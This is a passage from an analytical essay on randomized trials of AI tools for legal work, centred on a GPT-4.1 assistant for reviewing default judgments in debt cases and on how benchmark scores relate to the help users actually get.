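The most informative trial for comparing a tool's own score with its users' results involves debt cases. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment for the claimant. Staff at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes per case checking whether companies that bought old debts have met the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool on GPT-4.1 that recommends a yes or no on each requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the file (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

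They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly gave some of them the tool, and had everyone review 12 cases with up to ten minutes for each. The correct answers came from the majority of three trained annotators. Since each decision is a yes or no, the same measure works for the students, the tool and the two together:

| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
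| Last payment date and limitation period | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The tool cut the students' errors almost in half and saved them about a quarter of their time, or around 90 seconds per case. Students using the tool averaged only one point higher than the tool did alone, and Worledge and colleagues did not find this difference statistically significant.

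The table covers 204 reviews for each group, or 1,428 decisions on individual requirements. If all 66 students had finished 12 cases, there would have been nearly twice as many reviews, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. On these averages, the tool made about 104 wrong recommendations and the students who used it made about 90 wrong decisions. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the tool's mistakes. If so, they corrected at least 52 and missed at most 52, so at least 38 of their 90 errors came from overruling a correct recommendation.

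Eleven of the 204 reviews involved a defect that should have prevented any judgment. Students alone rejected eight of these, and students with the tool rejected nine. Most of the improvement in this category came from the other 193 reviews, where wrongful rejections fell from about 35 to 17.

The court has the opposite problem and needs help catching defective requests. In a random sample of more than 90 requests for default judgment, six had a defect of the kind the trial covered, but the court had rejected none on those grounds. The students were already much more suspicious than the court, so the trial is weak evidence on whether the tool would help staff catch more defective cases.

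Average accuracy can also hide a useful effect. The students' accuracy in judging whether the request matched the complaint rose by only about one point with the tool. They caught 17 of 18 defects with it and 11 without it, but slightly more false alarms almost cancelled the gain. Worledge and colleagues caution that the additional defects caught came from only one or two underlying cases. Even so, a defendant about to be charged too much would care far more about missed defects than about average accuracy.

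### From students to practising lawyers

All of these trials used law students, and there appears to be no published randomized trial of practising lawyers using the models of 2026. Worledge and colleagues mention an earlier test in which four software lawyers used a specialised model to check licences. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but the test didn't measure the change in accuracy.

Practising lawyers could gain less than students because they already know much of what a model can tell them, and in both GPT-4 studies the weaker students benefited most. But they could also gain more, since an experienced lawyer should be better at noticing that a case doesn't support the point it is cited for. Schwarcz co-wrote four of the studies in this section, all with Minnesota students among the participants or Minnesota faculty among the researchers, so repeating them elsewhere would be useful.

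The tasks were also short, allowing five hours at most, and students mostly received the facts they needed. A lawyer, by contrast, may spend months on a matter and learn new facts throughout. Over that time she might learn where a tool fails, or stop checking its output. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the Los Angeles court that could show whether either happens.

The trials used GPT-4, o1-preview and GPT-4.1, which developers have since replaced with much stronger models. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz called their results almost certainly a lower bound on how much AI can make legal work more efficient, partly because they expected better models and better-trained users. That is plausible for speed, but stronger models could also make users less careful.

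Graders' standards matter less in these trials than in a benchmark, because a harsh grader lowers the scores of both groups and may hardly change the difference between them. But a grader who likes polished prose will favour the group with the model, even without knowing who used it.

### Does a higher score mean more help?

None of these trials compares several models' benchmark scores with how much each model helped its users. The default-judgment trial comes closest, because it allows that comparison across seven requirements, though for only one tool. The tool helped most on the limitation period, where its score was lowest. It had little effect on the sworn declaration, where its score was highest but students were already right 97% of the time without it.

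Across the seven requirements, the students' gain has a correlation of about −0.7 with the tool's score and about 0.9 with the tool's lead over unaided students. Seven data points are very few, and the second correlation is partly an artifact, because a low score by chance among the unaided students increases both the lead and the gain. But it makes sense that a tool's value depends on what its users could do without it, which a benchmark can't measure without a lawyer baseline.

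The form of the help also matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students either summaries of legal complaints or highlighted complaints. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Those summaries could still score full marks for accuracy and completeness on a benchmark, even though they didn't help the students.

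A direct test would compare perhaps six models, from weak to strong, and a condition without AI. Practising lawyers would each do seven tasks, one in each condition, with tasks randomly assigned to conditions. Graders would apply the same rubric to the models' unedited drafts and the lawyers' finished work without knowing which was which. The researchers would save every draft and count the errors that lawyers corrected, missed or added. They would also time all the work, including checking.

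Such a trial would be expensive. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a five-point difference between two conditions with 80% probability would take about 250 pieces of work in each. This would require 250 lawyers and, at an hour per task, 1,750 hours of their time. Comparing each lawyer's own work across conditions could reduce these numbers somewhat. Adding lawyers wouldn't make up for the small number of models. With only six, even a correlation of 0.8 between score and gain would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the researchers should also compare gains across different types of task.

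The same data could help settle the dispute over partial credit. If lawyers can quickly repair a draft that misses two criteria, the weighted score should predict how much time they save. If they have to redo the research to find what is missing, the all-pass score should predict it better.
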